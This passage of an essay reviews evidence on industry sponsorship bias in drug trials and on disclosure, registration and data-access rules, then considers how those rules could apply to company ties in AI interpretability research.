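| 136 trials of treatments for multiple myeloma | 74% (for-profit sponsor) | 53% (nonprofit sponsor) | 1.40 |
| 409 of the most cited trials, 2019–2022 | 92% (industry alone) | 80% (industry and others) | 1.15 |

The study of much-cited trials reports an odds ratio of 2.9, which sounds far larger than the risk ratio of 1.15 but describes the same difference. Odds are the number of favorable trials divided by the number of unfavorable ones. They were 279 to 24 (about 11.6) when industry paid for everything and 85 to 21 (about 4.0) when it shared the cost. Readers who mistake the odds ratio for a risk ratio will think funding has a much bigger effect than it does.

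Companies might also get better results because they test better drugs, in which case the published results are true. *Treatment Success in Cancer* argues that this is to be expected, since companies pay for large trials only after years of research have made success likely.

Oostrom tested that explanation by comparing trials that tested the same drugs but had different funders. In the 1990s, for example, Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor as a rival to Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Oostrom made such comparisons across all the available double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug counted as sponsored if its maker had paid for the trial or had certain other ties to it, such as employing one of the authors.

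The same drug, tested against the same alternatives, appeared 49 percent more effective when its maker was involved. Its chance of being the most effective drug in the trial rose from 39 to 67 percent. Oostrom also found that companies test drugs that are more effective and compare them with weaker ones, so *Treatment Success in Cancer* is right about part of the raw difference. But drug quality cannot explain why the same drug does better when its own maker pays for the trial.

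### How an honest trial can favor its sponsor

A company can choose to test its drug against a placebo, which is easier to beat than the best existing treatment, and still report the trial accurately. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* looked at 157 trials in three leading journals and found that industry-funded ones more often used a placebo or no comparison treatment. Companies have a legitimate reason for some of these trials, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends testing new antidepressants against a placebo as well as against standard treatment. Direct comparisons of drugs can also favor the sponsor. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) found this in a study of 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol.

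Researchers can also choose which outcome to present as the main one. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a team measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If the paper presents that outcome as the main one and leaves out most of the others, readers will think the drug works. The team may sincerely believe it has found the outcome that matters.

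The best evidence is for selective publication. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published results of 74 antidepressant trials with the FDA's own files. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read every article would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51 percent positive.

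Oostrom likewise attributes most of the sponsorship effect to which trials get published. Trials with different funders were similar in length, dosage and the patients they enrolled, and adjusting for the differences that remained barely changed the effect. Adding unpublished trials reduced it considerably. The effect can arise without anyone falsifying anything if managers decide that disappointing trials are not worth writing up.

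### What authors tell journals

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) is a small group of editors whose rules many other journals use. ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) require authors to disclose anything that might bias their work or appear to. This covers jobs, consulting, shares, options, patents and fees, and may also cover rivalries and intellectual beliefs. Reviewers and editors must also disclose their ties and step aside if these could bias their judgment.

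Authors fill in a standard form. ACNR's *Author Disclosure*, a neurology journal's version of the instructions, requires them to report all support for the work itself, however long ago they received it, and any other relevant ties from the past 36 months. They should interpret relevance broadly, so someone who writes about how common high blood pressure is should list ties to any company that makes drugs for it, even if the article mentions no drug. The three-year window covers a consulting job that ended just before the study began, but not a job that the author hopes to get afterward.

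The paper must also explain what the sponsor did. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, asks for the funder's role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. One of its model statements lists Merck as taking part in everything from the design to the writing, which is more useful to a reader than a note that Merck provided funding. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a companion guide for trial plans, notes that support can also include free drugs, equipment, statistical analysis or medical writers.

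ICMJE treats deliberate failure to disclose as misconduct, but it cannot enforce its recommendations at other journals and does not monitor whether they comply. In May 2025 it stopped publishing a list of journals that claimed to follow the recommendations.

### What researchers tell their universities

Universities that take money from US Public Health Service agencies, such as the National Institutes of Health, must follow the service's rules on financial interests (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Financial Conflict of Interest Rules and Biomedical Research*). The government introduced the rules in 1995 and tightened them in 2011, cutting the main threshold from $10,000 to $5,000 (Federal Register, 2011).

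A researcher with ties to a publicly traded company adds up the past year's payments from it and the current value of any shares or options. A total above $5,000 is a "significant financial interest". A heart specialist with $2,000 in consulting fees and $2,500 in shares would be under the threshold, but another $600 for a lecture would put them over it. For a private company, payments above $5,000 count, and so does any amount of equity. The stricter rule for equity makes sense because private shares have no market price and may later be worth a great deal. Wilson reportedly received stock worth $13.5 million when another company bought Genovo in 2000.

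The rules also cover the financial interests of the researcher's spouse and dependent children. eCFR's *Responsible Prospective Contractors* (2011), which applies them to research contracts, requires researchers to report travel that a company pays for. Mutual funds are exempt if the researcher does not control the investments.

The parallel rule for grants, eCFR's *Responsibilities of Institutions regarding Investigator financial conflicts of interest*, requires researchers to tell a university official about their significant interests when they apply for funding, again every year, and within 30 days of acquiring a new one. The official decides whether each interest relates to the research and, if so, whether it could directly and significantly affect how the researcher designs, conducts or reports the work. An interest that meets both tests is a conflict, and the university must write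 a plan for managing it before spending any of the grant money.

A plan to manage a conflict of interest might require the researcher to disclose the interest in every paper, sell the shares, or leave part of the study to someone else. The university could also appoint an independent monitor. If the university discovers that it missed a conflict, it has 120 days to review the research for bias and must tell the funding agency if it finds any.

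These powers are much greater than a journal's, but the university exercises them over its own professors, whose grants and patents bring it money. The rules also cover only researchers' interests, so they would have applied to Wilson's shares in Genovo, whatever their value, but not to the University of Pennsylvania's shares.

### Public records of payments and trials

Universities and journals rely on what researchers tell them, but the Open Payments database gets its information from companies. Under a 2010 US law, makers of drugs and medical devices must report what they give to doctors and teaching hospitals, including meals, consulting fees, research money and ownership stakes. The law originally covered any payment of $10 or more, and smaller ones that added up to over $100 in a year. The government adjusts these limits for inflation. Anyone can search the database by a doctor's name.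 It now includes nurse practitioners and some other clinicians, but a biologist without a medical degree who takes a company's money usually won't appear in it.

Trial registration addresses selective publication and changes of outcome. Since 2005, ICMJE's member journals have refused to publish a trial unless its organizers entered it in a public registry before enrolling the first patient. The entry states what the trial will test and its main outcome, so readers can tell if the results never appeared or if the paper has a different main outcome. A 2007 US law also required many sponsors to post their results online, generally within a year of collecting the main data.

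### Who controls the data

Registration does not help much if only the sponsor can see the data. ICMJE tells authors to avoid agreements that limit their access to a study's data or their freedom to analyze and publish it, which would rule out the contracts that Dong and Olivieri signed. Editors can ask to see these agreements confidentially. If a company funded the study, editors can also ask the authors to sign a statement that they had full access to the data and take responsibility for the analysis.

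ICMJE (2026) has since added a section on this subject. It says that when academics work with a company, at least one of them should have accessed the original data and been able to take part in the analysis, and the research agreement should guarantee that access. ICMJE also tells authors not to list affiliations that contributed nothing to the work. This keeps authors from listing a famous institution only for its prestige, but it makes the disclosure form more important, because the author list may omit some employers.

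Giving outsiders access to trial data can reverse a conclusion. In 2001 a paper presented the antidepressant paroxetine as effective and well tolerated in teenagers, based on a trial sponsored by the drug's maker, GlaxoSmithKline. When Joanna Le Noury and colleagues reanalyzed the raw data in 2015, they found that the drug was no better than a placebo on any outcome the original researchers had chosen in advance, and that it could cause serious harm, including suicidal behavior.

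Journals have found it easier to get researchers to promise data than to share it. From July 2018, ICMJE required trial reports to state whether the authors would share data on individual patients. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (2021) examined 487 trials in three leading journals. Researchers had said they would share data from 334 of them, but only two of those data sets were publicly available online. Many of the others were supposedly available on request, so the number actually shared is probably higher.

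### How well people follow the rules

Open Payments made it possible to check researchers' disclosures against companies' records and see how much was missing. In 2018, Cole Wayant and colleagues checked 344 cancer doctors who had written up trials of newly approved drugs, and found that about a third had not fully disclosed payments from the trial's sponsor. That year *The New York Times* and ProPublica reported that José Baselga, the chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, had failed to disclose millions of dollars in company payments in dozens of articles. He resigned within days. Some mismatches between disclosures and the database are innocent, because the database contains errors and authors disagree about which payments are relevant.

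Compliance with the law on posting results is also poor. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked more than 4,000 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results for 64 percent of them, and on time for 41 percent. The government had not yet fined anyone. Companies did better than universities and other nongovernment sponsors, perhaps because they have staff for the paperwork and more to lose from a fine.

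Goldacre and others compared 67 trials in five top medical journals with their registered plans. Only nine reported their outcomes exactly as planned. The rest left out some planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. All five journals had endorsed guidelines against this.

Even so, registration seems to have improved the evidence. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was significantly smaller after journals began to require registration, and smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. Attitudes and other rules were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain all of the improvement. When Turner's group later repeated its comparison for newer antidepressants, it found that journal articles had overstated the drugs' benefits by 0.05 on the standard scale of effect sizes, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

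Registration also restrains researchers without company money. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials funded by the US government's heart institute. Before 2000, when registration became standard for these trials, 17 of 30 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterward. Better ordinary care may have made the benefits of new treatments harder to detect, but the drop is so large that flexible analysis probably produced many of the earlier successes.

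### Whether disclosure helps readers

People who learn about a conflict of interest are supposed to adjust for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins. Some participants guessed how much money a jar held after a brief look from a distance. Others, the advisers, examined the jar closely and suggested a value. Advisers who were paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who were paid for high guesses suggested about $20, or about $24 when they knew that the guessers had been told about this incentive.

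The guessers discounted the advice by only about $2, while disclosure had raised it by $4, so disclosure left them worse off. Cain and colleagues think that some advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that others felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning. The experiment used a coin jar, and its result may not carry over to scientific papers, which have reviewers and put reputations at stake. Disclosure had a better effect in a later study by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein. When advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down.

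Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American internists summaries of invented drug trials and randomly varied the trials' quality and funding source. When a summary disclosed that a company had paid for the trial, the doctors trusted the trial less and were less willing to prescribe the drug. This effect was about as large for rigorous trials as for weak ones. Doctors who react this way may protect patients from some bad studies but also ignore some good ones.

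Reviewers may not react to disclosures at all. In an experiment at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) randomly decided which reviewers would see the authors' disclosures. Across about 3,000 reviews, the ratings were almost the same either way. The reviewers may have judged the disclosed ties harmless, or they may not have known how much to adjust for them.

### The case that the concern is overdone

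Some doctors think medicine has become too suspicious of companies. Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist who writes for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued there in 2015 that people had come to treat ties to industry as a moral failing, and that this could drive experts away from useful work. Companies do most of the development, testing and manufacturing that drugs need to reach patients. Jeffrey Drazen, then the journal's editor, had responded to Kesselheim's experiment by urging doctors to judge a trial by its design and data rather than its funding. *Unique aspects of clinical trials of invasive therapies for chronic pain* points out that industry has sponsored all the recent large trials in its area, many of them well designed, and that some researchers have begun to question whether sponsorship causes bias.

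Three former editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Robert Steinbrook, Jerome Kassirer and Marcia Angell, replied to Rosenbaum that society expects judges to withdraw from cases in which they have a financial interest, even without proof that a particular judge would have ruled unfairly. They also distinguished between research that companies legitimately fund and the additional personal payments that researchers accept.

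The Cochrane review suggests that a trial's design does not reveal every important bias, so Drazen's advice would miss some. Sponsored trials passed the usual checks and still reported more favorable results. Someone reading a single well-run trial cannot see the disappointing ones that the company never published.

Rosenbaum's point about deterrence is harder to assess, because nobody keeps a record of collaborations that never started. The federal rules allow many company ties. A professor can usually keep a consulting job or even shares if the university has a plan for managing them, and a company can fund a trial without controlling its publication. But filling in forms takes time, and a researcher listed in Open Payments may worry about how the listing looks to patients who don't know what the money was for.

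Doctors could make better use of disclosures if they knew how much to correct a study's results. Oostrom estimates that removing the sponsorship effect would roughly halve the apparent advantage of a sponsored psychiatric drug over the others in its trial. The correction should be smaller for a registered trial, and no such estimate exists for most other kinds of research.

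## What AI papers disclose now, and what biomedical rules would change

Nobody can yet calculate a correction like Oostrom's for interpretability, because nobody seems to have compared the findings of interpretability papers with and without company ties. Researchers have mostly just counted the ties, and they have done so across AI as a whole.

### How common company ties are

The largest count covers language technology. For *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Maarten Bosten and Bennett Kleinberg used software to extract author affiliations from papers in the field's main archive. They classed an affiliation as a company if it contained a brand name such as OpenAI or a corporate abbreviation such as "GmbH". Of the 58,687 papers left after cleaning, 16,226, or 27.65 percent, had at least one company author. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked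 at 36 percent in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Over the whole period, it was 35 percent at EMNLP, the conference that Aitken and colleagues sampled, and 18 percent at workshops.

Bosten and Kleinberg describe all of these papers as containing a conflict of interest, but their own definition covers only academics who also hold a company affiliation. The count includes one-off collaborations between a Google engineer and professors with no company post. It also includes 1,574 papers written entirely by company employees, whose interest is obvious from the first page. Because it counts only affiliations, it misses company shares and free computing.

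A count of affiliations does not measure bias. Suppose 100 papers compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with a simpler method, and 40 of them have a company author. If the SAEs won in 30 of those 40 papers but in only 20 of the other 60, there would be reason to suspect bias. If they won in half of each group, this comparison would give no such reason. The affiliation count would be 40 percent in both cases. To look for bias, someone has to compare the papers' results, as the Cochrane reviewers did for drugs. Bosten and Kleinberg take no position on whether the ties do harm, and suggest that others use their data to find out.

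In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) looked beyond author lists for ties to companies in 10,772 papers published between 2015 and 2019 at three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR. Among papers with only academic affiliations, 15 to 20 percent named a company in the acknowledgments. Only three of all the papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

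Both figures are rough. A company's name in the acknowledgments may refer to a large grant, a donated graphics card or a friend who works there. Hagendorff and Meding searched for "conflict of interest" and "disclosure", so they would have missed a statement headed "competing interests". They also counted as companies Data61, Australia's national information technology laboratory, and the Vector Institute in Toronto, which gets most of its money from governments. But correcting for these problems could not plausibly raise the count from three statements to the hundreds one would expect if authors had routinely disclosed their ties.

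Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched the published CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for ties to 14 large technology companies. "Direct funding" in the table means a grant or award to the professor. "Any tie" also counts company money for the professor's doctoral or postdoctoral training and any past job at one of the companies, including internships. The last column shows how far the true share could be from the published one, because some professors' CVs were inconclusive.

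| Group and type of tie | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All professors, direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| All professors, any tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
| Authors of AI ethics papers, direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| Authors of AI ethics papers, any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

The often-repeated figures of 84 and 97 percent are probably too high. One tie of any kind was enough for a "yes", but a "no" presumably required a CV complete enough to rule out all three kinds, so professors without ties were more likely to be classed as unknown. An internship from 15 years earlier also counts the same as a current grant. Even the lowest possible figure, 47 percent, is large, but it comes from four of the richest departments in the world, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalizing from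 them.

### The comparison with tobacco

The "Grey Hoodie" in the title alludes to Project Whitecoat, through which the tobacco industry recruited scientists to oppose limits on secondhand smoke. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with health researchers. They then set up a council that by 1986 had given independent scientists more than $130 million. Most of the money funded research unrelated to smoking's effects on health. Lawyers often chose the projects and rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive.

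Abdalla and Abdalla see a similar pattern in the money that technology companies gave to research on AI ethics after public opinion turned against them in the late 2010s. They cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". They recommend ending or severely cutting financial relationships between companies and academics, a much stronger remedy than disclosure.

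Abdalla and Abdalla raise several objections to their own comparison of technology companies with tobacco companies. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is much harder to trace an injury to an algorithm than to a cigarette. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release documents that revealed their intentions. No such documents exist for technology companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot show that these companies mean to distort research. They chose the comparison partly to provoke a negative gut reaction, because academics who read early drafts had become defensive, but that reaction is not evidence about AI companies.

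The comparison fits interpretability even less well. Tobacco companies paid scientists to cast doubt on a danger that the companies had accepted internally. There is no sign that an AI company privately knows interpretability is useless while paying academics to praise it, and Google DeepMind published its own disappointing results on SAEs. Cutting all ties would also leave university researchers with few large models to study. The comparison is useful for how the council chose projects. It funded nearly 2,600 papers, many of them good, but kept money away from the question that mattered most.

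### What conferences and journals require

At AI conferences, "conflict of interest" usually refers to a reviewer who is too close to an author. ACL, the society that runs the main language technology conferences, says a person has a conflict if they wrote the paper, worked with or supervised one of its authors in the past five years, or shared an employer with one, or if anything else could bias their evaluation. ICML collects similar information to decide who may review what. These rules protect authors from unfair reviewers but give readers little information about what the authors stood to gain.

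Rules about authors' own interests are newer. NeurIPS had one by 2020, the year after Hagendorff and Meding's sample ends. The current version (NeurIPS, 2026) requires every accepted paper to list outside support for the work over the previous 36 months, including donated hardware and cloud computing. Authors must also list financial relationships with any broadly relevant organization, "regardless of the amount of compensation". The examples include sabbaticals, part-time jobs, lecture fees and a seat on a startup's advisory board, but not shares. The instructions end with a request for "all sources of revenue". Shares bring in no revenue until they pay a dividend or the owner sells them, so an author could leave out a large stake in good faith.

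ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors to disclose financial or other substantive conflicts when they submit a paper. Its example is industry funding for work that "evaluates or promotes the funder's product, system, or technology", which describes some interpretability papers. Under this 2026 rule, the two Google DeepMind employees who listed no affiliation on "Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" would presumably have to mention their employer. Disclosure would have made that paper more convincing, because readers would have learned that two of the people reporting the SAEs' failure had helped to build them.

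The other venues differ mainly in who sees the information. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) requires authors to disclose relevant affiliations and relationships confidentially. TMLR, the journal that published "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", collects competing interests at submission and reveals them after its decision. The Nature journals, which publish some AI research, require a statement covering financial and nonfinancial interests. They explicitly include shares, patents and anticipated employment, so a doctoral student about to join a company should declare the job.

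| Venue | What authors must disclose | Who sees it during review | Who sees it afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Support for the work and outside financial relationships | Nobody, because it is due after acceptance | Readers of the paper |
| ICML | Financial and other substantive conflicts | Program chairs and the integrity chair | Readers, in a brief summary |
| ACL | Relevant affiliations and relationships | The disclosure is confidential | The disclosure is confidential |
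| TMLR | Funding and competing interests | Editors but not reviewers | TMLR discloses it after the decision |
| Nature journals | Financial and nonfinancial interests, including shares and expected jobs | Editors, and usually reviewers | Readers of the paper |

Conferences hide these disclosure statements from reviewers because the statements could reveal who wrote an anonymous paper. Hiding them probably does little harm, since seeing disclosures hardly changed reviewers' ratings at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. ICML's program chairs can also share limited details with reviewers who need them to judge the work.

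The *Funding sources disclosure* from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, is a better model for the wording. FAccT asks about every organization in which an author has an interest that the paper may affect, which would cover shares without mentioning them explicitly. It adds that a disclosure "does not indicate a bias", which may make authors less reluctant to disclose.

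NeurIPS also requires authors to keep an online profile listing their affiliations for the past three years, including consulting that takes a day a week, so that the conference can prevent colleagues from reviewing each other. These affiliations are public, and a reader who suspects that a paper omits a company post can check them. The public listing does not include shares or computing credits.

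Some rules address skeptical findings more directly. Cahill and colleagues treat selective reporting as a breach of scientific integrity, even when it misleads readers unintentionally. They say the same may apply to authors who keep using an evaluation measure they know is flawed without acknowledging the flaw. Since the Bristol group showed that the usual automatic scores barely distinguish trained models from random ones, an SAE paper that relies on those scores without acknowledging this could fall under the rule. But the rule concerns what authors leave out of a paper, so it doesn't cover a study that nobody submitted. NeurIPS now lets authors label a submission "Negative Results", although it tells them to expect a high bar.

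### What professors must tell their universities

Most federally funded computer scientists in the United States get that funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF) or the military, so the health agencies' rules on financial interests often do not apply to them. NSF's own, older rule requires institutions with more than 50 employees to have a conflict-of-interest policy, under which researchers report significant financial interests that the funded work could affect. Payments count if they exceed $10,000 in a year. Shares count if they are worth more than $10,000 or make up more than 5 percent of a company. The interests of a spouse and dependent children also count, as they do under the health agencies' rule.

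The university decides whether there is a conflict and how to manage it, and has to inform NSF only if it cannot manage the conflict satisfactorily. Readers therefore learn about the professor's financial interest only if the university makes the professor disclose it or the conference asks about it.

### Five authors of a policy article

In 2024, seventeen academics and other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching AI rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reported in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that five of the seventeen had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The others had co-founded companies that new AI rules might affect, including Databricks, Together AI and World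 Labs.

In October 2024, a notice was added to the article saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations besides their universities, and that the piece reflected only their personal views. This partly answers the criticism, since readers learn that ties exist but not which authors have them or with which companies. Casper and colleagues do not accept the notice as disclosure.

The critics go too far in calling the ties "conveniently hidden", since anyone could have found out who co-founded Databricks. They also disagree with the article's argument, which gave them a reason to draw attention to its authors' interests. Nobody has shown that the five authors with companies would have written anything different without them. But a legislator reading the article should not have to look up seventeen biographies to learn of ties that one more sentence could have disclosed. The conference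 rules would not have helped, because the article was posted online for policymakers.

### One paper under the biomedical rules

A hypothetical case shows what biomedical rules would add. A professor owns 0.05 percent of an interpretability startup valued at $1.25 billion, a stake worth $625,000 on paper before any dilution from shares issued to later investors. The professor and a doctoral student use the startup's computing credits to test its method for detecting false statements inside an open-weight model. They report, and believe, that the method works better than a linear probe.

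| Biomedical rule | What it would reveal | Who would learn this | What it would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal disclosure (ICMJE) | The shares, the credits and the startup's part in the study | Editors, then all readers | Readers could allow for the interest |
| Control of data (ICMJE) | The terms of the research agreement, if editors ask | Editors | The professor should refuse a contract that gives the startup a veto |
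| Federal rule for health research | The shares, whatever their value | The university, and the public under some conditions | The university would have to manage the conflict before spending grant money |
| Registration | The models, datasets, rival methods and main measure, before the test | Everyone | Readers could see if the professor changed the test |
| Posting of results | The outcome, good or bad | Everyone | The professor could not quietly drop a failure |
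| Open Payments | The shares and perhaps the credits, as reported by the startup | Everyone | The professor could not conceal them by leaving them out of the paper |

None of these rules would stop the professor from publishing. The university's management plan would impose the most requirements. It might require a colleague with no stake in the startup to choose the rival methods and run the final comparison, because comparing against a weak linear probe is the easiest way to make the startup's method look good. It could also give the student a second adviser, who could support the student if the method failed.

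Both federal rules cover this professor's $625,000 stake, which is far above NSF's $10,000 limit. But when the startup was young, at a valuation of $10 million, the same 0.05 percent would have been worth $5,000. The health agencies' rule would still have covered it, since any equity in a private company counts, but NSF's would not. The health agencies' rule is clearly better for startups, because it covers a stake like this one before it grows 125-fold.

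Neither rule would apply if the startup's credits were the study's only outside support, although many universities use one policy for all research. Both rules concern a researcher's personal finances, and the startup gave the credits to the laboratory, so the university would know about the professor's shares but might not ask about the credits. NeurIPS would require the professor to list the credits but might not learn of the shares. Only someone who saw both disclosures would know that the professor had used the startup's computers to test a product whose success would make the professor richer.

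Many medical schools do not let a researcher with a significant financial interest run a trial on patients unless there is a compelling reason. An equivalent rule in interpretability research would let a professor with such an interest in a startup advise on its method but not lead tests of it.

Transluce already applies such a rule to itself. It refuses payment for assessing OpenAI but accepts free computing. The invented professor could do the same by taking the credits and giving up the shares. Transluce can afford to refuse payment because it has other funders. A university laboratory that turned down company money might have to drop the project, but a professor who sold some shares would give up only a possible gain.

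### Which rules would transfer

Disclosure rules would be the easiest biomedical rules to adopt, because the leading AI venues already require some disclosure. They could ask explicitly about shares and ask for values in broad bands, since readers now cannot distinguish a stake of $625,000 from a lecture fee of $600. They could also require a statement of what the sponsor did, as medical journals do. In interpretability research, that might include choosing the comparison methods.

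Conference rules don't cover a lot of interpretability research, which often appears first in blog posts, as Google DeepMind's post on SAEs and Cammarata's essay on neurons did. Scholars of competition law have tried to solve a similar problem by placing the duty to disclose on researchers themselves. Their international society, ASCOLA, expects members to disclose relevant funding whenever they discuss their research, including in interviews and on social media. It also encourages them to ask for a round of disclosures before conference talks. Magali Eben and Giorgio Monti, who served on the committee that updated the policy, explained it to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. ASCOLA has no authority over journals, but its members edit many of them.

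The same interview describes a limit of disclosure, based on a study by Barrios and colleagues in which experts and members of the public judged descriptions of research with possible conflicts of interest. The conflicts reduced experts' trust less in their own field than in other fields, and reduced the public's trust the most. Experts may be better at judging whether work in their field is sound, or they may find it hard to believe that a colleague is biased. Eben doubted that the pattern was general and was more suspicious within competition law, especially of authors who seemed to have left something out. Monti thought readers might have less reason for distrust if researchers had firm guarantees of independence, such as the Dutch requirement to publish findings that a funder dislikes.

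Registration would work well for confirmatory interpretability research, such as testing whether a startup's method beats a linear probe on 20 named datasets, but not for exploration, in which a researcher looks through thousands of features or neurons without knowing what they will find. A researcher who found an interesting neuron that way could still register a follow-up test of whether the neuron's label predicts its behavior on new text.

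In medicine, it is hard to run a trial first and register it later, because recruiting patients takes months and leaves records. An interpretability researcher can run the whole experiment overnight, see that the method wins, and post the plan in the morning as if it had come first. One remedy would be to register a test on a model that its developer has not yet released. Outside the company, only people with early access, who might include professors, could have tried the method on its weights in advance. Another remedy would be to let an independent group hold the test data.

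A fixed plan can also preserve a bad comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues thought they had found an advantage for SAEs until, partway through their study, they came up with a stronger probe. If they had registered the weaker probe and stopped there, the plan would have made a mistaken result look more trustworthy. Researchers should be free to add comparisons as long as they say which ones they planned.

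Interpretability research is easier to replicate without the sponsor than medical research is, if the model's weights are open. Repeating a large drug trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, while inneratom-ai checked part of Goodfire's work within weeks. Anyone could check the invented professor's result in the same way if the startup released its method. Otherwise, outsiders would have the model but not the tool needed to repeat the work. For a closed model, they would also need the developer's permission, and a second team working under the same contract would not be fully independent of the developer. Conferences could at least ask authors to state whether someone with no tie to the company could repeat the work.

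A payment database would need a law, because companies have little reason to publish a list of the academics they pay, and a voluntary list would omit the companies with the most to hide. Legislators had a strong reason to track drug companies' payments to doctors, which could influence what patients took and what public insurance paid for. They may not see an equally strong reason to track computing credits for computer scientists. Without a database, nobody can check AI authors' disclosures against company records, as Wayant and colleagues did for cancer doctors, or know how many of those disclosures are incomplete.

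### Objections

Interpretability experiments do not injure patients, which is a good reason not to adopt the strictest medical rules. The presumption that a researcher with a large stake should not run a trial exists mainly to protect the people in it, and a language model needs no such protection. The lack of patients is a weaker reason to reject disclosure and registration, which also protect people who rely on the results. A developer might release a model because a probe found no sign of deception, and many people could be affected if the probe does not work. The requirements could therefore depend on how people will use the result. A study of how a small model does arithmetic needs little more than a disclosure statement, whereas a test that a company cites as evidence of safety should have a registered plan and an independent replication.

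A disclosure takes minutes, and a plan for a test on 20 datasets can fit on one page, so neither should delay research much. A university committee could easily take two months to approve a management plan, which some will say is too slow for a field where ICML does not expect authors to discuss work that appeared less than two months before its deadline. But the main criticism of SAEs took more than a year to appear even without such rules.

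The objection that nearly everyone has ties is partly true, though the 97 percent figure exaggerates how common they are. The Alignment Journal, a new venue for safety research, announced its first editors and advisers in 2026. One editor is a Stanford professor who leads a team at Google DeepMind, another works at the University of Toronto and is chief scientist at the company Vijil, and one adviser works at both Toronto and OpenAI. A rule against all company ties would exclude people the journal needs.

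However, very few people have a tie to the company whose method a paper tests. A professor who once had a Google fellowship can fairly review a paper on the invented startup, and so can most people at OpenAI, unless OpenAI is trying to buy the startup. Journals and conferences should therefore ask about ties to companies that the result could help or hurt. This would also prevent authors from burying one important interest in a long list of trivial ones. As a further safeguard, a member of the Alignment Journal's advisory board can hear complaints against editors, so that editors do not judge their own cases.

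Financial rules also miss the professor who has no shares but has spent ten years on SAEs. ICMJE asks authors about rivalries and beliefs, but Bero and Grundy would leave such interests out, and it is hard to see what a disclosure could usefully add to a list of the professor's earlier papers. Registered plans and replications by people who expect the method to fail work better, because they constrain an enthusiast as much as a shareholder. Journals can also help by making failures easier to publish. The Alignment Journal says it would like more negative results, including refutations of published work. But it rejects without review interpretability papers that report findings about a model and make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. A student who showed that one startup's method fails on one model would probably have to publish elsewhere.
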